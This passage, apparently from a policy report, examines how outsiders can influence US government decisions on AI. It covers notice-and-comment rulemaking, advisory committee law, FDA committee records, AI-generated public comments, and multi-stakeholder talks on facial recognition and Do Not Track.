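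The White House budget office also reviews significant rules twice, before the agency publishes the draft and before it publishes the final version. In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee examined more than 1,500 regulations that went through this review and found that lobbying was associated with changes to the text.

The duty to answer comments comes mostly from the courts. The statute requires only a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose, but since the 1970s judges have interpreted it to require much more. In *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products* (1977), a federal appeals court refused to enforce an FDA rule against a company that smoked whitefish. The rule required processors to heat smoked fish enough to prevent botulism. Processors had commented that the heat would make whitefish unsaleable, but the FDA didn't answer them, and it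 hadn't disclosed the scientific data behind the rule.

Courts still enforce the duty to respond to comments. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court paused a plan by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to reduce ozone pollution that drifts across state lines. Commenters had asked whether the plan would still make sense if some states dropped out, and five of the nine justices thought the EPA had probably failed to give a reasoned reply.

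An agency can respond properly to public comments and still reject them all. Yackee describes this as a right to participate in rulemaking but not to influence it, and adds that courts generally defer to agencies on scientific and technical questions. In the example of the 40 tasks, a court would probably make the agency address the researcher's evidence but wouldn't choose the replacement tasks.

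### Where the duty to consult stops

Companies often follow guidance, such as policy statements and interpretations of existing rules, but Section 553 does not cover it. At some agencies, including the FDA, guidance outweighs formal rules.

An agency can also skip the procedure for "good cause", for example in an emergency. The FAA did this in 1994, when it imposed safety rules on air tours in Hawaii after a series of fatal crashes, and an appeals court accepted its reasons.

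Military and foreign affairs functions are exempt from the procedure. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared that all federal efforts to control the movement of people, goods, data and technology across US borders are a foreign affairs function. Courts don't have to accept such a broad reading, but an agency that restricts foreign access to AI models would probably rely on it.

The procedure also doesn't apply to the president's own acts, because the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an "agency" under the Act. Agencies that carry out a presidential order still have to follow section 553 if they write binding rules.

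Agencies use these exceptions often. In *Access Denied*, Minovi and Choiniere (2025) counted roughly 600 final rules that six science agencies issued in the first six months of Trump's second term, and found that 182 had skipped public comment. Their report, published by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, accuses the administration of evading the law. But that share, about 30 per cent, isn't unusual. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that between 2003 and 2010 agencies issued about 35 per cent of major rules and 44 per cent of other rules without first proposing them. Whether the 182 rules were lawful depends on why the agency skipped comment in each case.

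Several of these exceptions, and some that cover decisions about a single company, could apply to the federal review of frontier models under Executive Order 14409.

| Part of the review | Why section 553 probably doesn't apply | If Congress made the review compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| The executive order | The president is not an agency. | The order would stay exempt, but binding agency rules under the new law would not. |
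| The unpublished framework | It binds nobody, so it is closest to guidance. | The agencies would normally have to take comments, unless they had good cause or Congress exempted them. |
| The classified tests and threshold | They belong to a voluntary scheme, and the agencies could also claim a military function. | The military claim would matter much more. A court might doubt it for tests meant largely to protect hospitals and banks. |
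| The NSA director's decision that a model is covered | A decision about one model is not a general rule. | It would still not be a rule, though the developer might be able to challenge it in court. |
| Terms of access for officials and trusted partners | These are individual agreements, and section 553 exempts matters relating to contracts. | General terms that Congress or an agency imposed on every developer would look more like a rule. |

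The June export controls on Anthropic's models were compulsory, but the export control statute exempts such decisions from the notice-and-comment requirements in section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act and from the Act's provisions on judicial review.

The framework does not have to go through public comment, mainly because it is voluntary and less because its tests are secret. The procedural law does not adequately address a voluntary scheme that every leading company joins.

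An agency can consult people even when an exception applies. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register), which Trump later revoked, was outside section 553, just like Trump's 2026 order. But it told agencies to take into account, "as feasible", the views of academics, civil society and labour unions as well as industry. Trump's order gave only developers a role in the design.

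### Who comments and who prevails

Even where section 553 applies, companies submit most of the comments. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee 2006), the best-known study of their influence, covered more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that only comments from businesses had an important influence on the final rules, and that this influence grew as businesses' share of the comments rose. These were low-profile rules, with about 42 comments each on average, so the result may not hold for widely publicized ones.

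The imbalance can begin long before the comment period. In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) studied 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution from industries such as boat building and coke ovens. Law students sorted the EPA's records of its contacts with outsiders by date and sender. They also read the agency's account of the significant comments and coded each resulting change as weakening or strengthening the rule.

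| Average per rule | Industry | Public interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the EPA published a draft | 84 | 0.7 |
| Formal comments on the draft | 35 | 2.4 |

Companies and trade associations commented on every rule, and public interest groups on fewer than half. Of the significant changes the EPA made after the comments, 83 per cent weakened the rule. The agency rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

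The count of contacts is more convincing than the count of changes. The students often disagreed about how to code a change, especially the rare ones that favoured public interest groups, and they couldn't reliably separate large changes from small ones. Wagner and colleagues also suggest that the EPA may have opened with very strict drafts because it expected industry to push back, in which case some of the weakening would have been a negotiating tactic.

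It is fair for agencies to talk to companies early, because they need facts only the companies have. One EPA official said that without industry's help the agency would write "rules that are ridiculous". But this help can extend to drafting regulations. A corporate official described spending about nine months on a 300-page draft, which the company gave the EPA before the agency had really begun its own work. The official thought the draft had a "tremendous impact".

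Newer research on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, has found more mixed results. In *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Downing, Pündrich and Voelcker describe using a language model to read more than 65,000 letters on 417 rules that the SEC proposed between 1995 and 2024. Companies agreed with the proposed text 64 per cent of the time and ordinary retail investors 39 per cent of the time. By the final rule, the companies' advantage had mostly disappeared. Retail investors tended to agree with the SEC when it dropped a provision, which suggests they can help stop a rule but rarely get one written.

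The SEC also cited academics, lawyers and other experts far more often than their success would predict, so a citation in a final rule is weak evidence that an expert changed anything. These are correlations, and Downing, Pündrich and Voelcker don't claim that the letters caused the outcomes or that companies have captured the SEC. An agency could side with companies because they had the better argument.

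Carpenter et al. (2022) assembled over 260,000 comments on the rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. They found that wealthier organisations were more likely to take part and more likely to succeed, apparently largely because they could afford better legal and technical arguments. *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking* examined 182 rulemakings and found that local community groups and tribal governments were among the least likely to get what they asked for. Substantive change was more likely when public interest law organisations raised environmental justice concerns.

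Comments sometimes work for people without much money. The Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* reports research by Maraam Dwidar showing that agencies change rules in response to interest groups, especially coalitions of different kinds of organisation. *When Will They Listen?* found that agencies made changes on 42 per cent of the issues commenters raised about rules with large economic effects, though they were more willing to clarify wording than to change policy.

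If the agencies had published the AI framework as a proposed rule, the large developers would probably still have dominated the process. Their early look at a draft resembles what happens in the months before an ordinary EPA proposal. But the EPA then had to publish its draft, take comments from everyone else and defend its answers in court. Those later stages are a modest check, but they sometimes stop a bad rule and leave a record outsiders can use.

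### Mass comments and comments written by AI

An agency doesn't count comments as votes, so thousands of identical letters add little. In *Lost in the Flood*, Balla, Beck and colleagues studied 1,049 letter-writing campaigns across 22 EPA rulemakings. The EPA responded to the vast majority, but the final rules showed little consistency with what the campaigns had asked for. Form letters show an agency how many people care, which may matter to Congress, but they seldom contain a fact that would justify changing a technical rule.

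Fake comments were a problem before chatbots. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One 19-year-old student had submitted 7.7 million of them. Two years later Max Weiss, a Harvard undergraduate, submitted 1,001 computer-generated comments about Idaho's Medicaid programme to a federal website, where they made up more than half of the comments on it. People who tried to tell them from real comments did no better than chance. Weiss then withdrew them.

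It's unclear how common AI-written comments are now. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that energy projects and environmental rules are attracting large volumes of them, and that some agencies are considering ways to screen them out. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* used an AI detector on two recent FCC proceedings and found very few, though one of the two had only 61 comments. The institute discloses that an AI model wrote the post. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), a bill to help agencies manage mass and computer-generated comments, describes mass comments as a "vital part of the regulatory process".

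Screening comments for AI use could do some harm, because AI also helps people who find it hard to write to an agency. In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Arsenault and Kreps (2026) asked volunteers to draft comments with and without a language model. The model made writing easier for people at every level of education, and the comments they wrote with it were rated higher in quality. It didn't improve their understanding of the policy, so an agency might receive a polished letter from someone who has misread the proposal. Agencies would probably do better to check the evidence in a comment than to guess who or what wrote it.

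Public Citizen, a consumer group, warns that agencies could also use AI to draft rules and reply to comments, and that some have begun to use it in rulemaking. A post on the blog Notice & Comment argues that under section 553, writing serves as a sign that somebody has thought about the problem, and that this no longer works when reading and drafting take so little effort. In the worst case, one model would write the comment, another would summarise it and a third would draft the reply. A court could then see a record that appeared to show careful consultation, even though no official had considered the point.

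### Three open processes on AI

Federal bodies have consulted the public about AI in several ways. This table applies the four tests to three of them, with the 2026 framework for comparison.

| Process | Could outsiders see a draft? | Could they supply evidence? | Did they get a reasoned answer? | Could they change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework, 2021–23 | Yes, a concept paper and two full drafts | Yes, in writing and at workshops | Only in general terms | Yes |
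| Zero drafts, since 2025 | Yes, starting with outlines | Yes | NIST has no duty to give one | Yes at first, but a standards body can rewrite the text later |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | No | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| Federal framework, 2026 | Only some companies | Only people the agencies chose to consult | Unknown | Perhaps, for a few developers |

In a law that took effect in January 2021, Congress told NIST to write the AI Risk Management Framework. The framework is voluntary, so section 553 didn't apply, but NIST consulted widely anyway. It asked the public for information in July 2021, published a concept paper that December and full drafts in March and August 2022, and held three workshops. NIST received about 400 sets of comments on the drafts from more than 240 organisations, and published the final version in January 2023.

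The text changed noticeably during drafting. The first full draft sorted the qualities of a trustworthy AI system into technical characteristics, "socio-technical" characteristics and guiding principles, with fairness among the principles. The second draft replaced these categories with a single list that included fairness alongside safety and reliability. NIST also moved "govern", which covers who in an organisation is responsible for risk, from last to first among the framework's four functions. It published the comments and a summary of the early responses, but doesn't appear to have answered the later comments one by one, so outsiders can only guess which comments led to the changes.

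After this consultation, the final framework still leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable. It does state that when catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage them. The broad process may have made a vague text more likely, since 240 organisations can agree on a list of good qualities much more easily than on a limit on acceptable risk, but NIST had no power to impose such a limit anyway.

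Anyone can email NIST with ideas for its "zero drafts" pilot. NIST then writes a preliminary text and gives it to a standards body as a starting point. Joining an international standards committee, by contrast, takes money and years of meetings. In 2025 NIST published outlines for two preliminary texts, one on testing and evaluating AI systems and the other on documenting datasets and models.

The pilot has produced little that a developer could follow. No finished consensus standard based on a zero draft appears to have come out by early December 2026, which isn't surprising, because standards bodies often take years. One weakness of the design is that a small nonprofit might persuade NIST to require a particular test but have no seat on the committee that later removes it.

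The **AI Action Plan**, the Trump administration's general AI strategy, drew far more comments, but commenters had no draft to respond to. In February 2025 the White House asked the public what the plan should contain and accepted responses until mid-March. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) describes the finished plan, released in July 2025, as incorporating feedback from more than 10,000 comments.

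It's hard to know what "incorporating" means here. Anthropic said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its response, and the plan does direct CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, which Anthropic had wanted. Many individual commenters objected to companies training models on copyrighted work without permission, and the plan doesn't mention copyright. The White House might have had good reasons for leaving it out, such as the pending lawsuits, but it didn't have to explain the omission.

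The plan also recommends that NIST revise the AI Risk Management Framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. One provision, for example, calls for organisations to prioritise diversity and inclusion in the workforce that manages AI risks. NIST settled on the provision's wording after 18 months of drafts and workshops. Because the framework is voluntary guidance, section 553 would not require NIST to seek public comment before deleting the provision.

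## Advisory committees and research consortia

Unlike people who send an agency written comments, outsiders on an advisory committee can question officials and companies in person and press them if the answer is poor. If a committee of security researchers had reviewed the test with 40 intrusion tasks, a member could have asked why solutions to 12 of the tasks were already online.

### What the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires

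In 1970 a House committee complained that federal advisory groups had no common policy. A Senate committee later worried that people could use such groups to influence officials out of public view. Congress responded with the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, count 1,021 federal advisory committees in the 2023 fiscal year, including 264 in the health department and three in the housing department.

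A group counts as an advisory committee if the president or an agency establishes or "utilizes" it to get advice, and at least one member is not a federal employee. The name doesn't matter, so a task force or a working group can be a committee. The committee must:

- file a charter that sets out its mission;
- have a membership that is "fairly balanced" in its points of view;
- announce its meetings and hold them in public;
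- keep detailed minutes and let the public inspect its papers.

The committee can only advise, and federal officials make the final decision.

Of the legal requirements for federal advisory committees, balanced membership is the hardest to enforce, because the government picks the members and courts disagree about whether they can review its choices. In 2008 a federal appeals court in California refused to decide whether some trade committees needed a public health representative, because it thought the law gave judges no standard to apply. But in 2020 a judge in Washington ruled against a presidential commission on policing whose members all came from law enforcement.

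### Lawful ways around the Act

An agency that wants private advice has several options:

- **Individual advice.** An official can ask ten companies for their separate opinions, even in one meeting, without asking them to agree on a recommendation.
- **Contractors.** In *Byrd v. EPA* (1999), a federal appeals court held that a panel reviewing the EPA's work on the chemical benzene was outside the Act, because a contractor had set it up and run it.
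- **Subcommittees.** A subcommittee that reports to a parent committee, and not directly to an official, can meet in private. The parent then has to discuss the advice in public, but it may do little more than approve it.
- **Closed sessions.** An agency can close all or part of a committee's meeting to protect classified information or trade secrets, for example.

Some agencies have broader exemptions. The Act doesn't apply to committees of the CIA or the Federal Reserve, and the homeland security secretary can exempt that department's committees. CISA, the Treasury and the NSA are in charge of the federal framework for frontier models. Only CISA could use such an exemption, because it is part of the homeland security department. The Treasury and the NSA have no general exemption.

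Taking individual advice from ten developers in ten private calls is lawful, but a standing group in which the same developers work out joint advice would need open meetings and a balanced membership. The private calls probably produce worse advice, because no competitor or academic is listening who could correct a misleading answer.

### Whether the meetings on the AI framework fell under the Act

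Officials reportedly took feedback from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on a draft of the federal framework, then briefed a larger group of companies in August. None of this was open to the public, which would have been unlawful if the companies formed an advisory committee.

A recent case about climate science gives some support to the view that they did. In March 2025 the Energy Department secretly set up a Climate Working Group of five scientists who doubted established climate research. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* explains that the group's report went to the EPA, which allegedly used it to justify a proposal to end the legal basis for greenhouse gas rules. The government argued that the group had met only to exchange facts or information, which the Act allows. According to Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Must Follow Advisory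 Law, Court Rules* (2025), the judge rejected this argument in September 2025. The final judgment held that the group had given the department policy advice.

Developers who comment on a draft are also giving advice, and the June executive order told agencies to design the framework "with AI developers". If the same three companies met officials repeatedly and agreed on changes to the text, a judge could reasonably conclude that they formed a committee with a fixed membership and a purpose.

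But courts usually read the Act narrowly. In *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Act did not cover a committee of the American Bar Association that the government regularly consulted about possible judges, because the association ran the committee itself. In *In re Cheney* (2005), environmental and open-government groups claimed that industry lobbyists had effectively been members of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force. A federal appeals court held that outsiders who take part in a committee of officials don't become members unless they have a vote or a veto.

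The closest parallel is probably *Stark v. United States Election Assistance Commission* (2026), an opinion reproduced on the legal site LAW.co, because it also involved companies commenting privately on a draft voluntary standard. The commission writes voting-machine guidelines that some states make compulsory. In June and July 2020, its staff held five teleconferences with a working group of machine manufacturers, testing laboratories and NIST specialists. An earlier version of the guidelines had proved impractical, and the commission wanted to know which new requirements would be too hard or expensive to meet. Its executive director told the group that "we are not an official FACA board".

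The draft banned voting machines capable of wireless connections. The final version kept the ban but allowed wireless hardware as long as it could not be used. It also dropped a requirement that some encryption methods be open to public review for two years before certification. The manufacturers may not have caused these changes, but critics had no chance to answer the manufacturers in the meetings.

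Philip Stark, a member of the commission's advisory board, and the nonprofit Free Speech For People sued. The commission replied that it had asked for individual opinions and that the working group had never voted. On 28 August 2026 the judge dismissed the case without deciding who was right. The judge found the claim about the meetings moot because the group had disbanded and the nonprofit appeared to have all the records. The judge also held that Stark could not bring the claim that the commission had changed the draft without notice, because the right to review the draft belonged to the whole board.

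On these precedents, the August briefing on the AI framework almost certainly didn't need to be public, because officials were explaining a finished text and the companies had no known vote. The earlier feedback on the draft probably fell outside the Act too, unless records show that the three developers made joint recommendations. The White House's April idea for a working group of executives and officials to design the oversight process would have been harder to defend. The Accord's signatories can probably write best practices together without triggering the Act, even if officials later adopt them, because the companies would run their own meetings, as the Bar Association did.

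A win under the Act may also come too late to change a decision. In the climate case, the judge refused a preliminary injunction and, according to Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, accepted the release of records as a sufficient remedy. The privacy group EPIC succeeded more quickly in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). It complained that the commission, a 15-member body that Congress had created to study AI and national defence, worked almost entirely in secret. A federal judge ruled in June 2020 that the Act applied to the commission, and EPIC (2020) reported that it would hold its first public plenary meeting on 20 July. The commission's final report was then about eight months away.

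### Three bodies on AI

The government has set up several bodies through which outsiders could influence its work on AI. The three described here differed mainly in who belonged to them and how much the public could see.

| | National AI Advisory Committee | AI Safety and Security Board | AI Safety Institute Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | A law passed by Congress | Homeland security department, 2024 | NIST, 2023 |
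| Members | 27 experts at first, from companies, universities and nonprofits | 22 people at first, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia | More than 280 organisations |
| Openness | Public meetings, with videos and papers online | Private meetings | Mostly for members |
| Output | Two annual reports and many shorter recommendations | A voluntary framework for AI in critical infrastructure | Contributions to NIST's research and guidance |
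| Fate | Exists, but had no meetings scheduled in July 2026 | On a list for termination in March 2025 | New name and agenda in May 2026 |

The **National AI Advisory Committee** was the most open of the three. Its first annual report gave the White House 14 objectives and 24 actions (NAIAC, 2024). The committee published findings on AI safety in May 2024. In January 2025, a week after Trump took office, it voted for a draft report on ten priorities for his administration, according to Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025).

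The committee now seems dormant. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, a page last updated in July 2026, still invites nominations but asks readers to email for a list of current members. Officials can easily leave a committee idle even when Congress requires it to exist.

The **AI Safety and Security Board** had much less legal protection because the homeland security department had created it and could abolish it. On 20 January 2025 the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*, and two months later it put the board on a list for termination. In November 2024 the board had produced a framework that recommended, among other things, that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. Several of those developers had helped write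 it, but the board also included civil rights leaders and academics, so the chief executives at least had to make their case to people outside the industry.

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology is an advisory body with White House backing. *POTUS Appoints Pam Bondi To Artificial Intelligence Council* (Singh, 2026) reports that some of its members come from big technology companies. The council has existed in some form under most recent presidents, and like other advisory bodies it can't require a developer to do anything.

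### The consortium's new agenda and terms

NIST's AI safety consortium is a research partnership, not an advisory committee. Members sign an agreement with NIST and contribute expertise, data, models or facilities. NIST received more than 600 letters of interest when it opened the consortium. In the founding notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), it promised that the work would be "open and transparent".

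On 29 May 2026, NIST (2026) announced in the Federal Register that the consortium would become the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and that its research would change. According to the NIST press release, the consortium will now focus on measurement, innovation and adoption, and will promote the use of American AI. In 2023 NIST wanted members with expertise in AI safety, fairness, responsible AI and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). A NIST page updated in October 2026 lists none of these areas, though it still lists governance and explainability and adds security vulnerabilities. The page also repeats a sentence from the 2023 notice describing the consortium as a "hub for interested parties", but omits the words "open and transparent".

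Some of the work still concerns safety. One of the six task groups is writing a zero draft on testing AI systems, and another will look at how to measure chemical and biological risks.

Any organisation, domestic or foreign, can apply to join if it has something useful to contribute, but individuals can't. NIST screens applicants, then selects members on a first-come, first-served basis. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026) notes that NIST alone will decide who takes part in any research on national security. Only members get the complete list of activities.

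Members also accept limits on what they can say. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* gives a short approved statement about the consortium and tells members not to make any other public statements about it. They may repost NIST's announcements. They should send NIST drafts of opinion articles for clearance before publishing them, though it's unclear whether this covers articles on other subjects.

Some confidentiality is reasonable when companies share models and data. But if a university in the testing group thought a proposed cyberattack test was too easy and lost the argument to three large developers, it could not freely tell the public about the disagreement under these terms. A nonprofit whose main influence comes from publicity might do better to stay out and comment on the finished draft.

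### How often the FDA follows its committees

It's hard to tell whether the AI bodies changed any decisions, because they mostly gave general advice and the government rarely explained what it did with that advice. The Food and Drug Administration's committees have a much clearer record. The FDA asks outside doctors, statisticians and other experts to review a particular product, often before deciding whether to approve it. The company and the FDA's staff present their evidence, members of the public can speak, and the committee usually votes.

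Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross (2019) compared the votes at 376 FDA committee meetings from 2008 to 2015 with what the agency did next. The FDA disagreed with the committee's recommendation 22 per cent of the time. In three-quarters of these cases it was stricter than the committee, for instance by refusing a product the committee had supported. It was more likely to disagree when the committee was divided.

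A later study by Joseph Daval and colleagues (2023), limited to drugs and to the years 2010 to 2021, found that the FDA's actions matched 88 per cent of advisory committee votes. The agency approved 97 per cent of new drugs after a favourable vote and 33 per cent after an unfavourable one. The number of drug committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021.

These figures don't prove that the votes changed the FDA's decisions. Committees and officials see much of the same evidence and would often agree anyway, and the FDA chooses which products to send to a committee and what to ask it.

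The best-known disagreement between the FDA and one of its advisory committees was over the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. In November 2020 the committee considered whether one successful trial was enough evidence that the drug worked, given that a second trial had failed. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The FDA approved the drug the following June because it reduced a protein in the brain, which the agency thought was reasonably likely to help patients. Three committee members resigned. The committee couldn't stop the approval, but its public vote put pressure on the FDA to explain it. A congressional investigation later criticised the FDA's unusually close work with the manufacturer.

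### Conflicts of interest

People who know a product well have often worked for its maker. Federal ethics law treats a committee member who serves as an independent expert much like a government employee, but agencies can grant waivers. Members who openly represent an industry face looser rules because their allegiance is already known.

Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) examined 221 FDA drug advisory committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73 per cent of them, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict of interest, yet only 1 per cent of members withdrew. Excluding the conflicted members would usually have made the vote less favourable to the drug but would not have reversed the majority at any meeting.

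Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) studied the votes of almost 1,400 committee members between 1997 and 2011 and found a stronger effect for some kinds of conflict of interest. Members with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review voted for it about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for members without ties. Members who also had ties to its competitors showed no significant bias. The effect was largest for those who sat on an advisory board for that company alone.

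Conflicts of interest can matter most when a vote is close. In February 2005 an FDA committee voted 17 to 15 to let the painkiller Vioxx return to the market and 17 to 13 to keep a similar drug, Bextra, on sale. The New York Times reported that ten members had ties to the manufacturers and that nine of them had supported each drug. Without those ten members' votes, both decisions would have gone the other way. Two months later the FDA asked Bextra's maker to withdraw it anyway, and Vioxx never returned to the market.

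An AI committee could have more trouble finding independent members, since so many experts on frontier models work for a developer or depend on one for funding or access. If Pham-Kanter's results apply to AI, an agency should worry more about a researcher who advises one developer than about one who advises several. It would also need to disclose those ties, and outsiders can't check them without knowing the members' names.

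### What a public record adds to responsibility

An advisory committee may best help hold a developer responsible by creating a dated public record of what the developer was told. A 2001 meeting about the painkiller Vioxx is a good example. In 2000, a trial by its maker, Merck, found that patients on the drug had at least four times as many heart attacks as patients on an older painkiller. Merck argued that the older drug protected the heart. In February 2001, an FDA committee advised in a public meeting that doctors should know about the result. The label didn't change until April 2002, and Merck kept selling the drug until September 2004. In 2007, it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the lawsuits.

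The committee had no power over the label, and Merck's own trial was better evidence of what the company knew than anything the committee said. But after the meeting, Merck couldn't plausibly claim that the danger was too obscure for independent experts to take seriously.

A similar record could have helped the stroke patient in the earlier example. If security researchers had told the developer at a public meeting that its model could break into hospital networks, the patient's lawyers could use the minutes to argue that the attack was foreseeable. Journalists and legislators could also ask the developer what it had done about the warning, which would make it more answerable even if nobody sued. If officials gave the same warning in a private briefing, the patient might never learn of it.

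The record could also help the developer. If a balanced committee had examined its tests and found them adequate, a jury might reasonably believe that the developer had been careful. But if the developer's own consultants had dominated the committee, the patient's lawyers could use the membership list and disclosed conflicts of interest to challenge that conclusion.

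## Multi-stakeholder processes and their results

In a multi-stakeholder process, the groups that a rule would affect draft the text together, whereas an advisory committee can only tell officials what it thinks of their plans. Someone convenes the groups, and they follow an agreed rule for deciding when the text is finished. If a government convened such a process on the cyberattack test with 40 intrusion tasks, the researcher who found 12 of the solutions online could propose replacement tasks directly to developers, hospitals and consumer groups, but would then have to get enough of them to agree.

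Supporters expect multi-stakeholder processes to be faster than regulation, to draw on companies' knowledge and to produce rules that companies will follow because they helped write them. In *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking*, Tene and Hughes (2014) interviewed six participants in privacy negotiations and found few of these benefits. One of them, the computer scientist Jonathan Mayer, thought officials liked such processes mainly because calling for one is easy and doesn't require them to take a position.

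### Choices that shape the negotiations

The choice of convenor matters because a regulator can threaten to write its own rule if the participants fail to agree, while a standards body or a purely advisory agency can't.

A multi-stakeholder process also needs someone to write a draft. Participants can criticize a bad draft line by line, but a group without a draft tends to repeat the same general argument. The drafter has a lot of influence over what the others spend their time on.

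Multi-stakeholder processes usually decide by consensus, which gives every large faction some power to block a text. The value of this power depends on what happens without an agreement. If nothing changes, a faction that likes the present situation can reject every compromise without losing anything.

Attending meetings takes staff time even when the meetings are free. A company can pay a lawyer to attend 100 calls, but a small nonprofit may have one person for this subject who also covers five others.

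### The facial recognition talks

In February 2014 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, opened talks on how companies should use facial recognition. NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process* gives the goal as a "voluntary, enforceable code of conduct". Companies could choose whether to adopt the code, but the Federal Trade Commission could enforce it against those that did.

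The Obama administration had planned to combine such codes with a privacy statute. As Tene and Hughes explain, a company that followed an approved code would have been protected from enforcement of the statute. But Congress never passed it, so following a code gave companies no such protection.

The privacy groups wanted companies to get a person's permission before using facial recognition in many situations. At a minimum, they said in a joint statement published by the digital rights group EFF (2015), people should be able to walk down a public street without unknown companies tracking their movements and identifying them by name. According to the statement, industry participants would not accept even this, and could not agree on any concrete case where a company should need consent.

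On the industry side, NetChoice, a trade association for online businesses, thought the participants could agree on transparency, notice, data security and control over some sharing of facial data, according to a news report reproduced by Consumer Watchdog (2015). Under this offer, people might be able to stop a company from sharing a scan of their face with some outsiders, but not from making the scan.

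In June 2015, after 16 months of talks, nine advocates withdrew together. Susan Grant of the Consumer Federation of America blamed the design of the process, arguing in *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw* (2015) that companies had no incentive to agree to anything that might constrain their business.

Another of the nine, Alvaro Bedoya, pointed out that most leading companies already turned on facial recognition only for customers who opted in. CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards* reports his view that the trade associations took a weaker position than the companies they represented. This may be because an association has to keep its most reluctant members happy. If so, an agency that negotiates with associations may get a worse offer than it would from the best companies.

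The remaining participants continued, and at the last meeting, in June 2016, representatives of NetChoice and a biometrics trade association presented the draft, according to NTIA's *Agenda* (2016). The NTIA recorded only that "a group of stakeholders" reached consensus on it. The Consumer Federation of America objected in its *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016) that the text had no consent rule and merely "encouraged" companies to "consider" matters such as whether enrolment was voluntary. The Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, praised the text for balancing consumer protection with innovation, according to Next TV's *Agreement Struck on Facial Recognition Best Practices*.

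*When the Default Is No Penalty* (Kaminski, 2016) argues that federal privacy law was too weak to make companies bargain. Companies make concessions in negotiations if they expect a worse result without a deal. Here, they could expect no federal rule at all without a deal, and adopting a code would have increased their legal risk, since the FTC could enforce the code only against companies that had promised to follow it. An earlier NTIA process had produced a code on privacy notices in mobile apps, but few participants adopted it, according to the National Law Review.

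The Intercept (2015) quotes Bedoya pointing out that Illinois and Texas already banned companies from using facial recognition to identify people without their informed consent. Facebook users in Illinois sued under the state's law over a feature that suggested names for faces in photographs, and in 2021 a judge approved a $650 million settlement. So the rule that industry would not discuss in Washington was workable enough for a state to enforce, at least against a company as rich as Facebook.

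### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was a browser setting. When a user turned it on, the browser sent the character "1" with every request to a website, meaning that the user preferred not to be tracked. Deciding how the website should respond was harder.

Advocacy groups first proposed a Do Not Track list in 2007, and the FTC's chairman endorsed the idea in 2010. Browser makers added a Do Not Track signal within months. In September 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web, convened a working group to define the signal and its meaning.

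Some advocates thought it was wrong to collect any data about the browsing of people who had objected. Advertising companies said they needed the data for several purposes. In July 2013 the Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of industry groups, proposed that companies limit how long they kept the addresses of pages a user had visited. Under the proposal, companies could still record, for example, that the user seemed to be "interested in travel", according to the law firm Perkins Coie (2013).

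The two sides also disagreed about facts. Shane Wiley of Yahoo argued that companies could make data anonymous enough by replacing each user's identifier with a scrambled code. Mayer and the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten replied that someone could still work out who the user was. Tene and Hughes found that the group had no way to settle such questions.

The procedure made agreement harder. The W3C required consensus but didn't define it clearly. At an early workshop, participants hummed to show which definition of tracking they preferred. The chairs had little authority to impose a compromise or even to close an issue. By March 2014 the group had held 105 conference calls, typically 90 minutes each, and still hadn't settled on a definition of "tracking".

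Membership cost large companies more than $68,000, and nonprofits between $2,250 and $7,900. The group listed 99 participants from 42 organisations, plus seven "invited experts" who paid nothing. The advertising coalition attended alongside several of its member associations and some of their member companies. Mayer thought the industry had packed the group to block agreements it disliked, not to win votes. But the companies also fought each other, and small firms complained that large ones dominated.

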